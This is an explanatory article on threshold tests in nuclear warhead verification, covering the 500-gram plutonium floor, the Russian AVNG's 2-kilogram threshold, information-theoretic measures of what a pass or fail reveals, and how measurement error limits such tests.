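The age test used 1 January 1997 as its dividing line. The date came from the Plutonium Production Reactor Agreement, which Vice President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, signed on 23 September 1997. Three Russian reactors were still making weapons-grade plutonium, partly because nearby Siberian cities depended on them for heat and electricity. Russia agreed to convert the reactors by 2000 and, until then, to keep their new plutonium out of weapons.

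According to the White House fact sheet reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Gore-Chernomyrdin Commission* (1997), US monitoring was to cover all such plutonium that Russia reprocessed (chemically separated from used reactor fuel) in 1997 or later, which meant plutonium that the reactors had made since the beginning of 1995. Johnson describes the date more loosely, as when the plutonium was created.

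The difference matters because the instrument estimates age from americium, which reprocessing also removes, so the measured age and the age defined in the agreement both start at reprocessing. A pit made from old plutonium could therefore look new if somebody had purified the metal again after 1996.

Monitors under the reactor agreement were to measure randomly chosen containers and confirm that the plutonium inside was weapons-grade and new, so that Russia could not secretly substitute old material and keep the new plutonium for weapons. The demonstration system tested for the opposite, showing a green light when the plutonium was old. Both uses depend on the two governments' agreement that no plutonium separated after the date would enter a weapon.

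The three reactors ran far longer than planned. They closed between 2008 and 2010, according to NTI's *Russia's Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management, Use and Disposition* (2024). By then Russia had separated 15 tons of plutonium newer than the cutoff date, out of an estimated stock of 128 tons. It holds the 15 tons as oxide at a plant in Siberia. The date therefore still divides the Russian stock into a large part that could have come from weapons and a smaller part that should not have.

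A host reveals very little by accepting such a threshold. A pass shows that the plutonium is older than a date in a public agreement, as everyone should expect if the host has kept its word. The United States had even less to reveal, because it had shut down all fourteen of its production reactors by 1989.

However, a fixed date becomes harder to apply as plutonium ages. The machine has to convert the date into an age on the day of the measurement, so the dividing line was about three and a half years in August 2000 and is 30 years at the end of 2026. In August 2000, plutonium separated in mid-1998 was about half as old as plutonium separated in mid-1996. Today the two are about 28 and 30 years old, so a much smaller percentage error in the measured age would put one of them on the wrong side of the line.

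### The unexplained 2 kilograms

The Trilateral Initiative settled its isotopic ratio but left the mass threshold to be set for each facility. In autumn 2001, Langner and colleagues wrote that the parties had still not defined a value for the mass threshold and that it would most likely be "inventory specific".

A threshold can be set for a single store rather than for every pit in a country. Containers in one store may all hold similar amounts, so the threshold can be higher and exclude more dummies. But if the host accepts the number, the inspector learns that every container in the store should exceed it. The host is still publishing a floor, though for a smaller group of items, and its secrecy officials must still decide whether that is acceptable.

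The AVNG, the Russian version of the Trilateral system, had numerical thresholds by the time Russian scientists demonstrated it in 2009. Razinkov, Kondratov and colleagues (2010) report in *AVNG System Objectives and Concept* that it tested for a plutonium mass above 2 kilograms and a ratio below 0.1. The contract for the work dates from November 2001.

Razinkov and colleagues describe the mass threshold as an agreed value, but they do not explain who proposed 2 kilograms or why. The abstract of *Testing the AVNG* lists the same figure among the system's "unclassified attributes", also without giving a reason. Unlike the origin of the 500-gram threshold, the origin of the 2-kilogram threshold is not on the public record.

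A plausible explanation is that the 2-kilogram threshold came from the form in which Russia planned to store its plutonium. Russia wanted to melt its pits into two-kilogram balls. A container with two balls, as the later US design assumed, would easily pass a 2-kilogram test, while a container with one would hold no more than the threshold. If so, the number revealed nothing about Russia's pits. But no source makes this connection, and the figure may have been a convenient round number for a demonstration.

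The scientists measured only samples made for the demonstration, so they could not determine whether 2 kilograms was a safe threshold for real weapon components. The United States could not simply have used that threshold for its own intact pits either. The public minimum of 500 grams does not show whether every US pit contains more than 2 kilograms, so a green light at 2 kilograms would have revealed new information. American officials would first have had to declassify a higher minimum, if one was true.

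### A number that researchers may use

Warheads contain highly enriched uranium as well as plutonium. In October 2013 the Department of Energy approved a 500-gram detection threshold for uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates. The one-sentence decision, Eckroade's *Declassification Determination*, permits use of the threshold "for purposes of warhead/weapon component verification technology research". According to an accompanying note, the results of measurements on actual weapon components remain classified.

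William Eckroade was a senior official in the department's Office of Health, Safety and Security, which was then responsible for declassification. The determination cites the Atomic Energy Act and applies the usual test of undue risk. It doesn't explain why the figure is 500 grams, although the figure for plutonium is the same.

In 1999 the department released a fact about real pits, from which anyone can conclude that a genuine pit should contain more than 500 grams of plutonium. In 2013 it only gave permission to use a number for uranium. Engineers can now design a uranium detector around 500 grams, test it on unclassified samples and publish how it performs, but they can't conclude that every US uranium component contains at least that much, because the department has not said so.

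The threshold is therefore useful in the laboratory but not yet in an inspection. If an inspector pointed the finished detector at a real component, the result would disclose whether that component held more than 500 grams of uranium-235. The note covers this case, even if the result is only a red or green light. Before inspectors could use the detector under a treaty, an official would have to make a further determination releasing either a floor for uranium components or the results themselves.

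Even so, the permission helps researchers. Without it, readers might suspect that a threshold a laboratory picked for its own experiments reflected secret knowledge of warheads. An official number lets scientists in different laboratories, including those without access to secrets, work on the same problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Department of Energy Declassification Decisions* dates the decision to 21 October 2013 and lists no later decision extending the threshold to real components.

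### A floor can be published only once

The host gives up information when it publishes a floor. Later inspections of genuine items at the same threshold reveal nothing more, however many there are, because each green light only confirms a public fact. But the host has given up that information even if the inspections never happen. No treaty has used the 500-gram threshold, yet the fact behind it has been available to every government since 1999.

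This makes a low first offer attractive to the host. It can release a higher floor later if inspectors insist on a stricter test, but it can't make a floor secret again if it proves too revealing. An inspector who wants a higher number has to persuade the host to make another permanent disclosure.

Changing a published limit can reveal information, as the history of US thermonuclear weapons suggests. In 1959 officials allowed the publication of some of these weapons' sizes and weights, but kept secret the existence of any less than 24 inches across or under 2,000 pounds. In 1960 they lowered the limits to 18 inches and 690 pounds. In 1988, according to the Department of Energy, they declassified the fact that thermonuclear weapons 8 inches or more across existed or could be designed. No single limit revealed the size of the smallest weapon, but a foreign analyst who compared the successive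 limits could see how far American designers had shrunk their weapons.

A mass floor could have the same effect. If US designers one day built a pit with 400 grams of plutonium, the 1999 statement would become false, and a machine set at 500 grams would reject a genuine weapon. The government could correct the floor, but lowering it would reveal to anyone who read the list that a lighter pit now existed.

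## What a pass or a fail reveals

A green light at a 500-gram threshold would add nothing to public knowledge of US pits, but one at 2 kilograms would. To choose between thresholds, a host needs to know how much each would reveal, which requires an exact definition of "reveals nothing".

*Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, by Philippe, Barak and Glaser, applies the cryptographic idea of a zero-knowledge proof to physical objects. Such a proof convinces someone of a claim and reveals nothing beyond its truth. Under the paper's definition, any two items that have the claimed property must produce the same observations with the same probabilities. Suppose the claim is that an item contains more than 500 grams of plutonium, and the inspector sees only a red or green light. If the measurement is exact, an item with 600 grams and an item with 5 kilograms both turn the light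 green every time, so the inspector can't tell them apart. The paper concludes that a trusted barrier that shows only red or green can count as a zero-knowledge proof.

This definition protects less than a host might expect. A threshold one gram below a pit's true mass satisfies it as well as a threshold of 500 grams does, because the inspector still learns only that the claim is true. But with the one-gram margin, the claim itself gives away the secret mass. To protect its designs, the host needs a stricter condition, that every design the inspector thinks possible for a genuine item must produce the same answer.

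### Genuineness and design

Under the stricter condition, a good threshold lets an inspector learn from the light whether an item is genuine, but not what its design is if it is genuine.

*Mutual information* expresses this in numbers. It measures how much, on average, observing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, the amount a person learns on finding out which of two equally likely possibilities is true. Let G stand for whether the item is genuine, D for its design and Y for the colour of the light. A good threshold then satisfies both of these conditions:

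- I(G; Y) > 0, so the light is evidence about whether the item is genuine
- I(D; Y | genuine) = 0, so among genuine items the light is unrelated to the design

Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues, in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, start from a similar requirement, that an ideal barrier should leave the inspector's beliefs about the protected quantity unchanged. This is possible only if the quantity and the barrier's output are statistically independent. They call this the central dilemma of barrier design, because the facts that would prove a declaration are often related to the facts the host wants to hide.

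A threshold can avoid the dilemma because the result has to be independent of design only among genuine items. The light can turn green for every genuine item, whatever its design, and still turn red for a dummy.

### How many bits a pass conveys

The calculations below are illustrative and assume an exact measurement. Suppose the item is genuine. Before the test, the inspector assigns a probability to each design the item might have. Let P be the total probability of the designs that would pass.

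When the light turns green, the inspector rules out every design that would have failed. The remaining probabilities add up to P, so the inspector divides each of them by P to make them add up to 1 again. Every surviving design, including the real one, is now 1/P times as probable as before. The information gained, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of that factor:

information from a pass = log₂(1/P) = −log₂ P

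Suppose the inspector believes before the test that a genuine item will pass with probability P. If P is one half, a pass doubles the probability of each surviving design and gives the inspector 1 bit of information. A pass reveals nothing about the design only when P is 1, because then the inspector was already certain that every genuine item would pass. This is the case exactly when the threshold is at or below a floor that the inspector already knows.

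The formula is standard in information theory. In *Belief in Information Flow*, Clarkson, Myers and Schneider use it to measure how much an attacker learns about a secret by running a program and watching its output. They prove that if the program makes no random choices, the attacker's beliefs become more accurate by −log₂ of the probability the attacker had given to that output.

This example uses an invented object called a brell, whose mass is measured in invented units called dots. The inspector knows that a genuine brell weighs between 1 and 9 dots and considers every mass in that range equally likely.

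| Threshold (dots) | Chance that a genuine brell passes | Bits from a pass | Bits from a genuine brell's fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Cannot happen |
| 2 | 7/8 | 0.19 | 3 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 3 | 0.19 |

A pass at 5 dots halves the range of possible masses, from 8 dots wide to 4. A pass at 8 dots narrows the range to 1 dot wide, which is three halvings, so it conveys 3 bits. A pass at 1 dot does not narrow the range.

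The threshold of 1 dot can still expose dummies. Suppose the inspector thinks a sealed box is equally likely to hold a brell or a dummy, and that a quarter of dummies would weigh more than 1 dot. A green light then raises the probability that the item is genuine from 50 to 80 percent, and a red light lowers it to zero. On average the light conveys about 0.55 bits about whether the item is genuine, and it conveys nothing about the mass of a genuine brell. If the parties lowered the threshold to zero, every box would pass and the inspector would learn nothing.

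A light with only two colours can convey 3 bits in a single result, but the average over passes and fails, weighted by the inspector's probabilities, is never more than 1 bit. At 8 dots, for example, the inspector expects a pass, which conveys 3 bits, only one time in eight. But a host whose brells all weigh more than 8 dots can't rely on that average, because the inspector is bound to see a pass.

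### Why a fail can reveal more

By the same reasoning, a fail by a genuine item conveys −log₂(1 − P) bits. When the inspector is confident that genuine items pass, 1 − P is small, so a fail is very informative. At a threshold of 2 dots, a pass by a genuine brell conveys only 0.19 bits, but a fail conveys 3 bits because it shows that the brell weighs between 1 and 2 dots.

Clarkson and colleagues give a similar example with a password. An attacker is 98 percent sure that the password is A, and gives B and C 1 percent each. Trying A gives the attacker 0.03 bits of information if it works and 5.64 bits if it fails. After a failure, the attacker is less certain than before, because B and C are equally likely, but the probability the attacker assigns to the correct password has risen from 1 percent to 50 percent.

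In an inspection, a red light could also mean that the item is a dummy. If the threshold is above the known floor, the inspector can't tell a dummy from an unusually light genuine item. The host can either accept the suspicion of cheating or try to prove that the item is genuine, which would confirm that it is light. A threshold at the floor avoids this choice because no genuine item fails. Philippe and colleagues warn more generally that zero-knowledge proofs guarantee secrecy only if the host's claim is true and the host follows the procedure.

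Information also accumulates across tests. Clarkson and colleagues prove that an attacker's gains from a series of trials add up to the total improvement in the attacker's beliefs. If a brell passes tests at 5, 7 and then 8 dots, each pass gives the inspector 1 bit, and the total of 3 bits is the same as from a single pass at 8. If an agreement lets inspectors change the threshold between visits, they can therefore search for the mass.

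Testing many items at one threshold can also reveal information about the stock as a whole. If 40 out of 100 genuine brells passed at 5 dots, the inspector would learn that about 40% of the host's stock has at least that mass, though not the exact mass of any brell. If the threshold were a known floor, all 100 would pass, as the inspector already expected.

The number of lights also affects how much an inspection reveals. Six attributes with a light each can produce 64 combinations, while one combined light can produce only two results. If that single light turns red, the inspector doesn't know which property is missing. In *On Attributes and Templates for Identification of Nuclear Weapons in Arms Control*, Kane, Lemley and colleagues (2000) thought it very likely that the parties would have to combine several measurements behind the barrier to protect sensitive information.

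### A pass at 500 grams and at 2 kilograms

For a US pit that the host has already declared to contain plutonium, the published floor makes P equal to 1 at 500 grams, so a pass conveys 0 bits about its design. That floor covers only US pits. If Russia submitted a pit to the same test without publishing its own floor, an inspector who thought a few Russian pits might be lighter than 500 grams would learn a little from a pass.

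Suppose instead that an inspector applied the 2-kilogram threshold of the Russian AVNG to an intact US pit and, for illustration, gave the pit an 80 percent chance of passing. A pass would convey 0.32 bits of information. If a genuine pit failed, the result would convey 2.32 bits and show that the pit contained between 500 grams and 2 kilograms. The public record doesn't show what probability a well-informed inspector would assign, so nobody without access to classified information can calculate the true figures.

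The same threshold would be harmless if the inspector already knew that the container should hold two 2-kilogram balls. P depends on what the inspector knows about the declared items, so no mass threshold is safe or unsafe in itself. An item passes the isotopic ratio test by falling below the threshold, so for that test the host needs a publicly known maximum rather than a minimum.

### What the host reveals by negotiating

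A host can reveal much of the information before any measurement, by agreeing to a threshold. Agreeing implies that the items it plans to submit will pass, because if genuine items failed, the host would appear to be cheating. If the inspector did not already know this, the agreement conveys the −log₂ P bits, and the later passes only confirm them.

Attributes have to describe real warheads, so they "may constitute sensitive information themselves", according to *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017). Kane and colleagues explain that a barrier can hide where an item falls within an agreed range, but can't hide the range itself. For example, a range of weapon component dimensions narrow enough to be useful would be classified, so the two sides could not agree on it in an unclassified discussion. Kane and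 colleagues think that ranges wide enough to cover many different weapon designs could also admit objects that are not weapons.

The course of the bargaining can reveal more than the final threshold. Suppose that all of a host's brells weigh the same, and that the inspector proposes thresholds of 3, 5 and 7 dots in turn. The host accepts 3 and 5 but refuses 7. If the inspector knows that the host accepts every threshold its brells would pass and refuses the rest, the inspector can conclude before testing any boxes that the mass lies between 5 and 7 dots. This narrows the range from 8 dots to 2, a gain of 2 bits of information.

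Computer scientists have studied the same problem in databases that refuse questions to protect privacy. The lecture slides *Query Auditing* warn that refusals can reveal sensitive data. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies*, another set of slides, gives an example in which the secret is a person's age. The system refuses a question if the answer would lead the questioner to assign more than 15 percent probability to the person's actual age. Because this rule depends on the actual age, a refusal is a clue to it. The remedy is to refuse whenever any possible age would break the limit, so that the decision doesn't depend on the actual one.

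A host can follow the same principle by accepting thresholds at or below its published floor and refusing all others. An outsider who knew the floor could predict every reply, so the replies would reveal nothing. But the host must refuse some thresholds that its items would easily pass. To accept a higher threshold, it must first publish a higher floor, which also discloses information. For example, announcing that every brell weighs at least 5 dots gives 1 bit to anyone who had thought all masses from 1 to 9 equally likely. The host's secrecy officials can, however, consider the disclosure openly before the negotiators commit themselves.

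The principle also applies to results that the host can withhold. Philippe and colleagues describe an inspection in which the inspector supplies the barrier. The host operates it, commits to the results so that it can't alter them later, and then takes the device apart to look for hidden functions. To protect itself against a rigged device, the host releases the results only once it is satisfied that there are none. But if the host released every pass and withheld every fail, withholding a result would reveal a fail, so the host must base its decision on the device and not on the result.

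### Whether a common or very low number helps

A common threshold for both countries can reveal less than one tailored to each arsenal, because it need not lie just below either country's lightest pit. But each country that accepts it still implies that its own items will pass. MacArthur, Hauck and Smith (2013), in *Confirmation of Nuclear Treaty Limited Items*, note that treaties are often reciprocal, so each country must judge a technique both as host and as inspector. A common number has to suit both hosts, and if one insists on lowering it, the other may guess that some of that country's items would fail at the higher number.

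Using a common threshold, an isotopic ratio of 0.1, kept Russia's definition of weapons-grade plutonium out of the test. But a Russian item that passed would still have revealed that its ratio was below 0.1. That disclosure was harmless only to the extent that everyone already expected it.

A deliberately low threshold works better. If the inspector is 99 percent sure that every genuine item would pass, a pass reveals only about 0.014 bits of information, which few hosts would worry about. A genuine item that failed would reveal 6.6 bits, but the host knows the masses of its own items and can set the threshold low enough that they all pass.

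However, the way the host picks the low number can undo the protection. Suppose the host always sets the threshold at half the mass of its lightest brell. An inspector who discovers this habit and sees a threshold of 3 dots knows that the lightest brell weighs 6 dots. MacArthur, Hauck and Smith state the general requirement that the reason for choosing an attribute must be as free of secrets as the result on the display. The Department of Energy gave no reason for the 500-gram floor, so outsiders have no formula for working back to the mass of the lightest pit. They also can't confirm that the choice of 500 grams was unrelated to that mass.

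A low threshold therefore solves most of the secrecy problem, as long as the host doesn't derive it from the secret in a way others could reconstruct. Its main drawback is that more dummies can get past the inspector.

### Published measures of a barrier's performance

For decades, engineers designed information barriers by rules of thumb, such as keeping the design simple and using several layers of protection. Reinhardt and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States knew of no earlier work on the underlying theory. A companion paper, *Facilitating International Cooperation through a Metrics Framework for Comparative Assessment* (Bonin, Uribe and colleagues, 2020), describes international work on verification as fragmented and proposes a common framework for measuring how well different methods perform.

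Reinhardt and colleagues propose scoring a barrier by the mutual information between its output and the secret. The mutual information depends on what the inspector believed beforehand, which the host can't know, so they search all the beliefs an inspector might hold and use the worst case.

A simulation tested the idea on an item containing caesium-137 and either cobalt-60 or yttrium-88. The host wanted to prove that the item was legitimate without revealing which second isotope it contained. A detector counted gamma rays between 579 and 735 keV, and the barrier displayed "Valid" if the count fell within an agreed range. The container could instead be empty or hold one of three fakes.

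One barrier used a single range centred between the expected counts of the two legitimate items. With a fairly wide range, it leaked nearly 0.8 of a possible 1 bit about the second isotope. A second barrier, with a separate range around each legitimate item's count, leaked a large amount at every width. Reinhardt and colleagues suggested that a single, very narrow range might be a reasonable design for this example. But their count rates imply that even the widest range they suggested would reject a legitimate item about 40 percent of the time, because the counts fluctuate.

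The score of 0.8 bits is high for a barrier that nearly always accepts both legitimate items, partly because the worst case includes inspectors with very unusual beliefs. For example, an inspector who was sure that the container held either the legitimate item with cobalt or a fake with yttrium would infer cobalt from a "Valid" display. An inspector who knew that the item was legitimate would learn almost nothing from the same display. A host that wants to protect only its legitimate designs should therefore restrict the calculation to legitimate items, or the score will make some safe barriers look dangerous.

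Macdonald and Kemp (2018), in *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols*, take account of the possibility that the inspector starts with mistaken beliefs. They divide what the inspector learns, on average, into two parts:

- *natural learning*, the mutual information between the warhead's properties and the measurement, calculated from the true probabilities
- *corrective learning*, which measures how far the results the inspector expected differ from the results that really occur

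The host can calculate natural learning without guessing what the inspector believes. Macdonald and Kemp recommend it as a lower bound on total learning and show that no general upper bound exists.

For a threshold test, this lower bound can badly mislead the host. Suppose every brell in the host's stock weighs between 6 and 7 dots and the threshold is 5. All of them pass, so the true probability of a pass is 1 and the natural learning is zero. But an inspector who considered every mass from 1 to 9 equally likely still gains 1 bit, all of it corrective. At any threshold between the lowest mass the inspector considers possible and the host's true minimum, the natural learning is also zero and the inspector still learns something. A host that calculated only the natural learning would conclude that all these thresholds were safe.

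Macdonald and Kemp also compared their measure with the usual one, which counts any reduction in the inspector's uncertainty as learning. They simulated 10,000 warheads, each with a single secret property, and up to 100 measurements of each. Their measure correlated at 0.88 with the error in the inspector's estimate, against 0.45 for the usual one. In another simulation, they added a random number, unknown to the inspector, to each measurement. The inspector grew more confident in an estimate that was wrong by 9.5 units on average. This counted as learning under the usual measure, while their measure fell in almost all cases.

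These results come from simulations of very simple items. No data from real inspections were available because, according to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement with another party.

Research on software security suggests that a single score may not be enough to measure a leak. *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (Ngo and Huisman, 2013) compares two programs that handle a secret 64-bit number. The first reveals the whole number if it is a multiple of eight, and otherwise reveals almost nothing. The second always reveals the last nine bits. By the usual average, the second is worse, because it leaks 9 bits and the first leaks 8.17. But an attacker who gets only one guess would much prefer the first, which gives away the entire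 secret one time in eight.

Scores designed for an attacker with one guess can give the same rating to tests that usually reveal very different amounts. Ngo and Huisman apply one such score to a password check and to a test of whether a number lies in the upper half of its range, which is a threshold test at the midpoint. Both tests score 1 bit, although a wrong guess at a long password reveals almost nothing. Such scores also assume that the attacker has to guess the whole secret exactly, but an attacker may benefit from guessing only a part or a property of it (Alvim 2018). A foreign weapon designer, for instance, might find a rough upper limit on the mass useful even without the exact figure.

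The host must also decide how much each secret matters, since one bit of information about a pit's shape may do more harm than one bit about its mass. Macdonald and Kemp suggest scoring each property separately and combining the scores with weights that the host chooses. They expect the host to keep the weights secret from the inspector, because they would reflect sensitive information about the weapon.

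## How error and substitution limit a low threshold

Two measurements of the same item give slightly different masses because detectors count radiation that arrives at random, through containers and packing whose effects the inspector may not know. An item near the threshold can therefore pass one measurement and fail the next. A low threshold makes an honest host's warhead less likely to fail, but it also makes it easier for a dishonest host to pass the test with something other than a warhead.

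### False rejection and false acceptance

A *false rejection* happens when a genuine item fails, and a *false acceptance* when an item passes that should have failed. Their frequency depends on the item's true mass m, the threshold T, and the typical size of the measurement error σ (its standard deviation). If the errors follow the usual bell curve, then

probability of a pass = Φ((m − T)/σ)

Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve that lies below z. The fraction inside Φ is the item's distance from the threshold, measured in typical errors. An item exactly at the threshold passes 50 percent of the time, an item one typical error above it 84 percent, and an item three typical errors above it 99.9 percent. In the isotopic ratio test, a genuine item has to fall below the threshold, so m and T change places.

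In the invented brell example, a genuine brell now weighs 6 dots, a dummy weighs 4, and the typical error is half a dot.

| Threshold (dots) | Genuine brell fails (false rejection) | Dummy passes (false acceptance) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Almost never | 98% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 50% |
| 4.5 | 0.13% | 16% |
| 5 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 5.5 | 16% | 0.13% |
| 6 | 50% | 0.003% |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, whereas a more precise measurement reduces both. If the typical error were a quarter of a dot, a threshold of 5 would produce each mistake only 0.003 percent of the time. But greater precision requires longer measurements, because the random error in a count shrinks only with the square root of the counting time. For the US demonstration of 2000, reducing the error in the isotopic ratio from about 10 percent to 1 percent would have taken about a hundred times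 as long, so an hour of counting would have become about four days.

The two mistakes also add up differently over a whole inspection. If a host submits 1,000 genuine brells at a threshold of 5 dots, about 23 fail, and each failure looks like cheating. At 4.5 dots only one or two fail. A host that slips in ten dummies needs all ten to pass. Even at 4 dots, where each dummy has an even chance, that happens less than once in a thousand attempts. An inspector can therefore tolerate a fairly high rate of false acceptance per item, as long as dummies pass only by luck. At 3 dots they need little luck, and all ten pass about 79 percent of the time.

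Johnson leaves the balance between the two mistakes to be decided case by case, because it depends on politics and how a facility operates as well as physics.

### What repeated measurements give away

The natural response to a false rejection is to measure the item again. But every run near the threshold gives the inspector more evidence about the mass. An inspector who knows the share of runs that an item passed can use the formula in reverse:

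m ≈ T + σ × Φ⁻¹(share of passes)

Φ⁻¹ converts the share of runs passed back into a number of typical errors. Suppose the threshold is 5 dots, the typical error is 0.5 dots, and a brell weighs 5.5 dots. The brell passes about 84 runs in 100. From that share, the inspector calculates a mass of 5.5 dots, with an uncertainty of about 0.08 dots. A single reading of the hidden mass would have an uncertainty of 0.5 dots, so the inspector learns the mass more precisely from 100 red and green lights than from one reading.

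A brell of 8 dots is above the same threshold by six times the typical error, and would fail about once in a billion runs. After it passes all 100 runs, the inspector can say with 95 percent confidence only that the brell weighs more than about 5.9 dots. Ten thousand passes in a row would raise that figure to 6.7.

This method works only on errors that vary at random from run to run. If a badly calibrated detector always reads 10 percent high, the inspector's estimate will be 10 percent high too, however many runs there are.

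Random error therefore weakens the guarantee that a threshold test offers when the measurement is exact. The brells of 5.5 and 8 dots both exceed the threshold of 5, but with an error of half a dot, the first passes 84 percent of the time and the second almost always, so the test is no longer zero-knowledge.

Measurement error also means that a threshold set at a published floor may not be safe. The accuracy that the draft US specification demanded for mass corresponds to a typical error of about 6 percent. If the lightest US pit held 550 grams of plutonium, a figure chosen for illustration, it would fail a 500-gram test about one time in fifteen, and the failure rate over repeated runs would reveal its mass. If the lightest pit held a kilogram, it would essentially never fail. Only people with access to the secret know how wide the real margin is. Engineers who want few false alarms and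 officials who want no leaks both prefer genuine items to be many typical errors above the threshold.

### Plutonium standards for the AVNG

The AVNG, the three-light Russian system with thresholds of 2 kilograms and 0.1, is the best evidence of how a threshold works with kilograms of plutonium. To test it, Russia made four sealed standards of plutonium oxide powder, as Livke, Hauck and colleagues describe in *Reference Material Manufacture and Certification for the AVNG*. The Mayak plant extracted the plutonium from spent power-reactor fuel. A laboratory then analysed ten samples of each mixture, and the Russian standards agency certified the values.

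The demonstration at Sarov in June 2009 lasted three days. The right-hand column gives the number of measurements that Kondratov, Livke and colleagues describe in *AVNG System Demonstration*.

| Item | Plutonium (kg) | Isotopic ratio | Correct answer | Measurements described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy standard | 3.477 | 0.072 | Passes mass and ratio | 1 |
| Light standard, low ratio | 0.994 | 0.072 | Fails mass, passes ratio | 2 |
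| Light standard, high ratio | 0.999 | 0.254 | Fails mass and ratio | 3 |
| Standard near both thresholds | 2.006 | 0.107 | Passes mass, fails ratio | 0 |
| "Imitator" containing other radioactive sources | None | None | No plutonium present | 1 |

The machine showed the correct lights all seven times. The imitator gave off fission neutrons and gamma rays at many energies, but not at the energies typical of plutonium. In the seventh measurement, the operators disguised a standard as a secret item, so that the machine ran with its barrier closed.

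Seven correct results alone are weak evidence of a low error rate, because a machine that got one measurement in three wrong would still have a 6 percent chance of getting all seven right. Every item was also far from the thresholds, which is a better reason for confidence. The closest was the ratio of 0.072, 28 percent below the threshold of 0.1.

The fourth standard would have been a much harder test. Its specification called for 2,000 grams and a ratio of 0.10, exactly the two thresholds, and the finished item exceeded the mass threshold by only 6 grams, or 0.3 percent. In slides with the same title as the paper, Livke, Bulatov and colleagues (2010) report a check of the standards by another laboratory, using four neutron counters that were not part of the AVNG. The measured masses differed from the certified values by up to 4.5 percent, far more than that margin, because impurities in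 the powder and the size of the containers complicated the counting. If the AVNG had a typical error of 2 percent, the fourth standard would pass the mass test about 56 times in 100. With an error of 10 percent in the ratio, as in the US demonstration, it would also pass the ratio test about a quarter of the time, although it should fail.

The errors in the two tests are also connected, because the AVNG used the isotopic ratio to calculate the mass, as Razinkov and colleagues explain. The neutrons come mainly from plutonium-240, so if the machine underestimates the share of plutonium-240, it overestimates the total mass of plutonium. For example, if it measured the fourth standard's ratio as 0.099 instead of 0.107, a simplified calculation with only the two isotopes would give a mass of 2.15 kilograms, about 7 percent too high. The same error would turn the ratio light green and make the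 mass light more likely to turn green. Two green lights from such a machine are therefore weaker evidence than two green lights from independent tests.

An item this close to the thresholds is a poor choice for a demonstration, because even a well-built machine would sometimes show the wrong light, but it is useful for calibration. An inspector who knows the true mass and watches many runs can work out how far the machine's real switching point lies from 2 kilograms, by the same reasoning that would expose the mass of a secret item. According to the abstract of *Testing the AVNG*, the builders used the standards to test the thresholds before the visit, with the barrier open and closed. Smith and MacArthur (2019), in the annotated bibliography *AVNG*, note that much of the data in that paper concerns the detectors.

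### An instrument that reads low

Random error averages out over a long measurement, but other errors do not. One example comes from the Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS), which Sandia National Laboratories in the United States built in 1999 to inspect complete weapons. A neutron multiplicity counter has to surround the item, and one that fit a whole weapon would be big and expensive. TRADS instead used a single germanium detector on a cart. The detector stood a metre from the centre of the item and counted gamma rays for ten minutes.

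An analyst must know an item's shape, which is secret, to correct for plutonium's absorption of its own gamma rays. Mitchell and Tolk (2000), in *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System*, avoided the problem by calculating the smallest amount of plutonium that could have produced the measured spectrum. Their program assumed that the plutonium absorbed none of its own radiation and that any material in front of it was uniform. It estimated how much material the gamma rays had crossed by using those that had lost a little energy on the way out.

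They published results for two unclassified objects. The program estimated about 330 grams of plutonium-239 for a plate 2.3 millimetres thick that contained 375 grams, and 290 grams for a solid ball that contained 2,230. The ball held about six times as much plutonium as the plate but got a lower estimate because most of its radiation never escaped. A longer measurement would not have helped. For the plate, counting for 2,000 seconds instead of 100 made almost no difference.

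This kind of error poses little risk to an inspector, since the true mass should be at least as large as the estimate. It is a problem for the host, whose items can fail when they should pass. For such balls to pass, the threshold would have to be below 290 grams, about an eighth of the plutonium-239 in each. At 500 grams, every one would fail. Mitchell and Tolk call these underestimates the method's greatest weakness. Seager still warned in the slides *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (2007) that the mass threshold may have to be considerably lower than the actual mass.

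Göttsche and Kirchner suggest that a similar consideration could explain the 500-gram threshold of the 2000 demonstration. Its designers may have wanted a threshold low enough that a genuine item would exceed it even if undeclared shielding reduced the reading. However, that demonstration measured mass with neutrons, which escape from plutonium much more easily than gamma rays do.

Containers can also distort neutron counts. Göttsche and Kirchner simulated a 2-kilogram plutonium ball inside a type of storage container certified in the United States. The detector counted 33 percent more neutrons than from the bare ball, mainly because the packing slowed the neutrons and made them easier to detect. A host could share the container's design or let the inspector calibrate the detector with an empty container, but in a complete warhead the materials around the plutonium are themselves secret.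 Göttsche and Kirchner conclude that no measurement of a quantity is robust without enough information about shielding, even by the methods that specialists usually trust.

The errors are even larger for uranium. Uranium-235 emits so few neutrons on its own that the inspector has to fire neutrons into the item and count the fissions they cause. The number of neutrons that reach the uranium depends on its shape and surroundings. Operators usually correct for this by calibrating with a similar object, which an inspector doesn't have. Even in favourable conditions, the most efficient counter needs about a kilogram of uranium-235 to reach a precision of 1 percent in 1,000 seconds, and a more common model needs 4 kilograms. The 500-gram uranium threshold that US researchers may use would therefore be harder to apply reliably than a 500-gram threshold for plutonium.

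### The US–UK measurements

American and British specialists tested a cheaper approach in England in 2011 and in joint campaigns in 2013 and 2014. In *Fission Meter Information Barrier Attribute Measurement System*, Kerr, Decman and colleagues (2018) describe how they adapted a portable neutron detector, designed to help counter nuclear terrorism, to report only whether a mass was above or below a threshold. In the 2011 exercise, it successfully measured an item whose contents its operators did not know.

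The instrument detects plutonium-240, so the user has to convert the threshold. A threshold of 500 grams of weapons-grade plutonium corresponds to about 25 grams of plutonium-240. To calculate the mass, the program also needs the fraction of neutrons that the detector catches. The developers estimated this fraction from many earlier measurements with the same model of detector.

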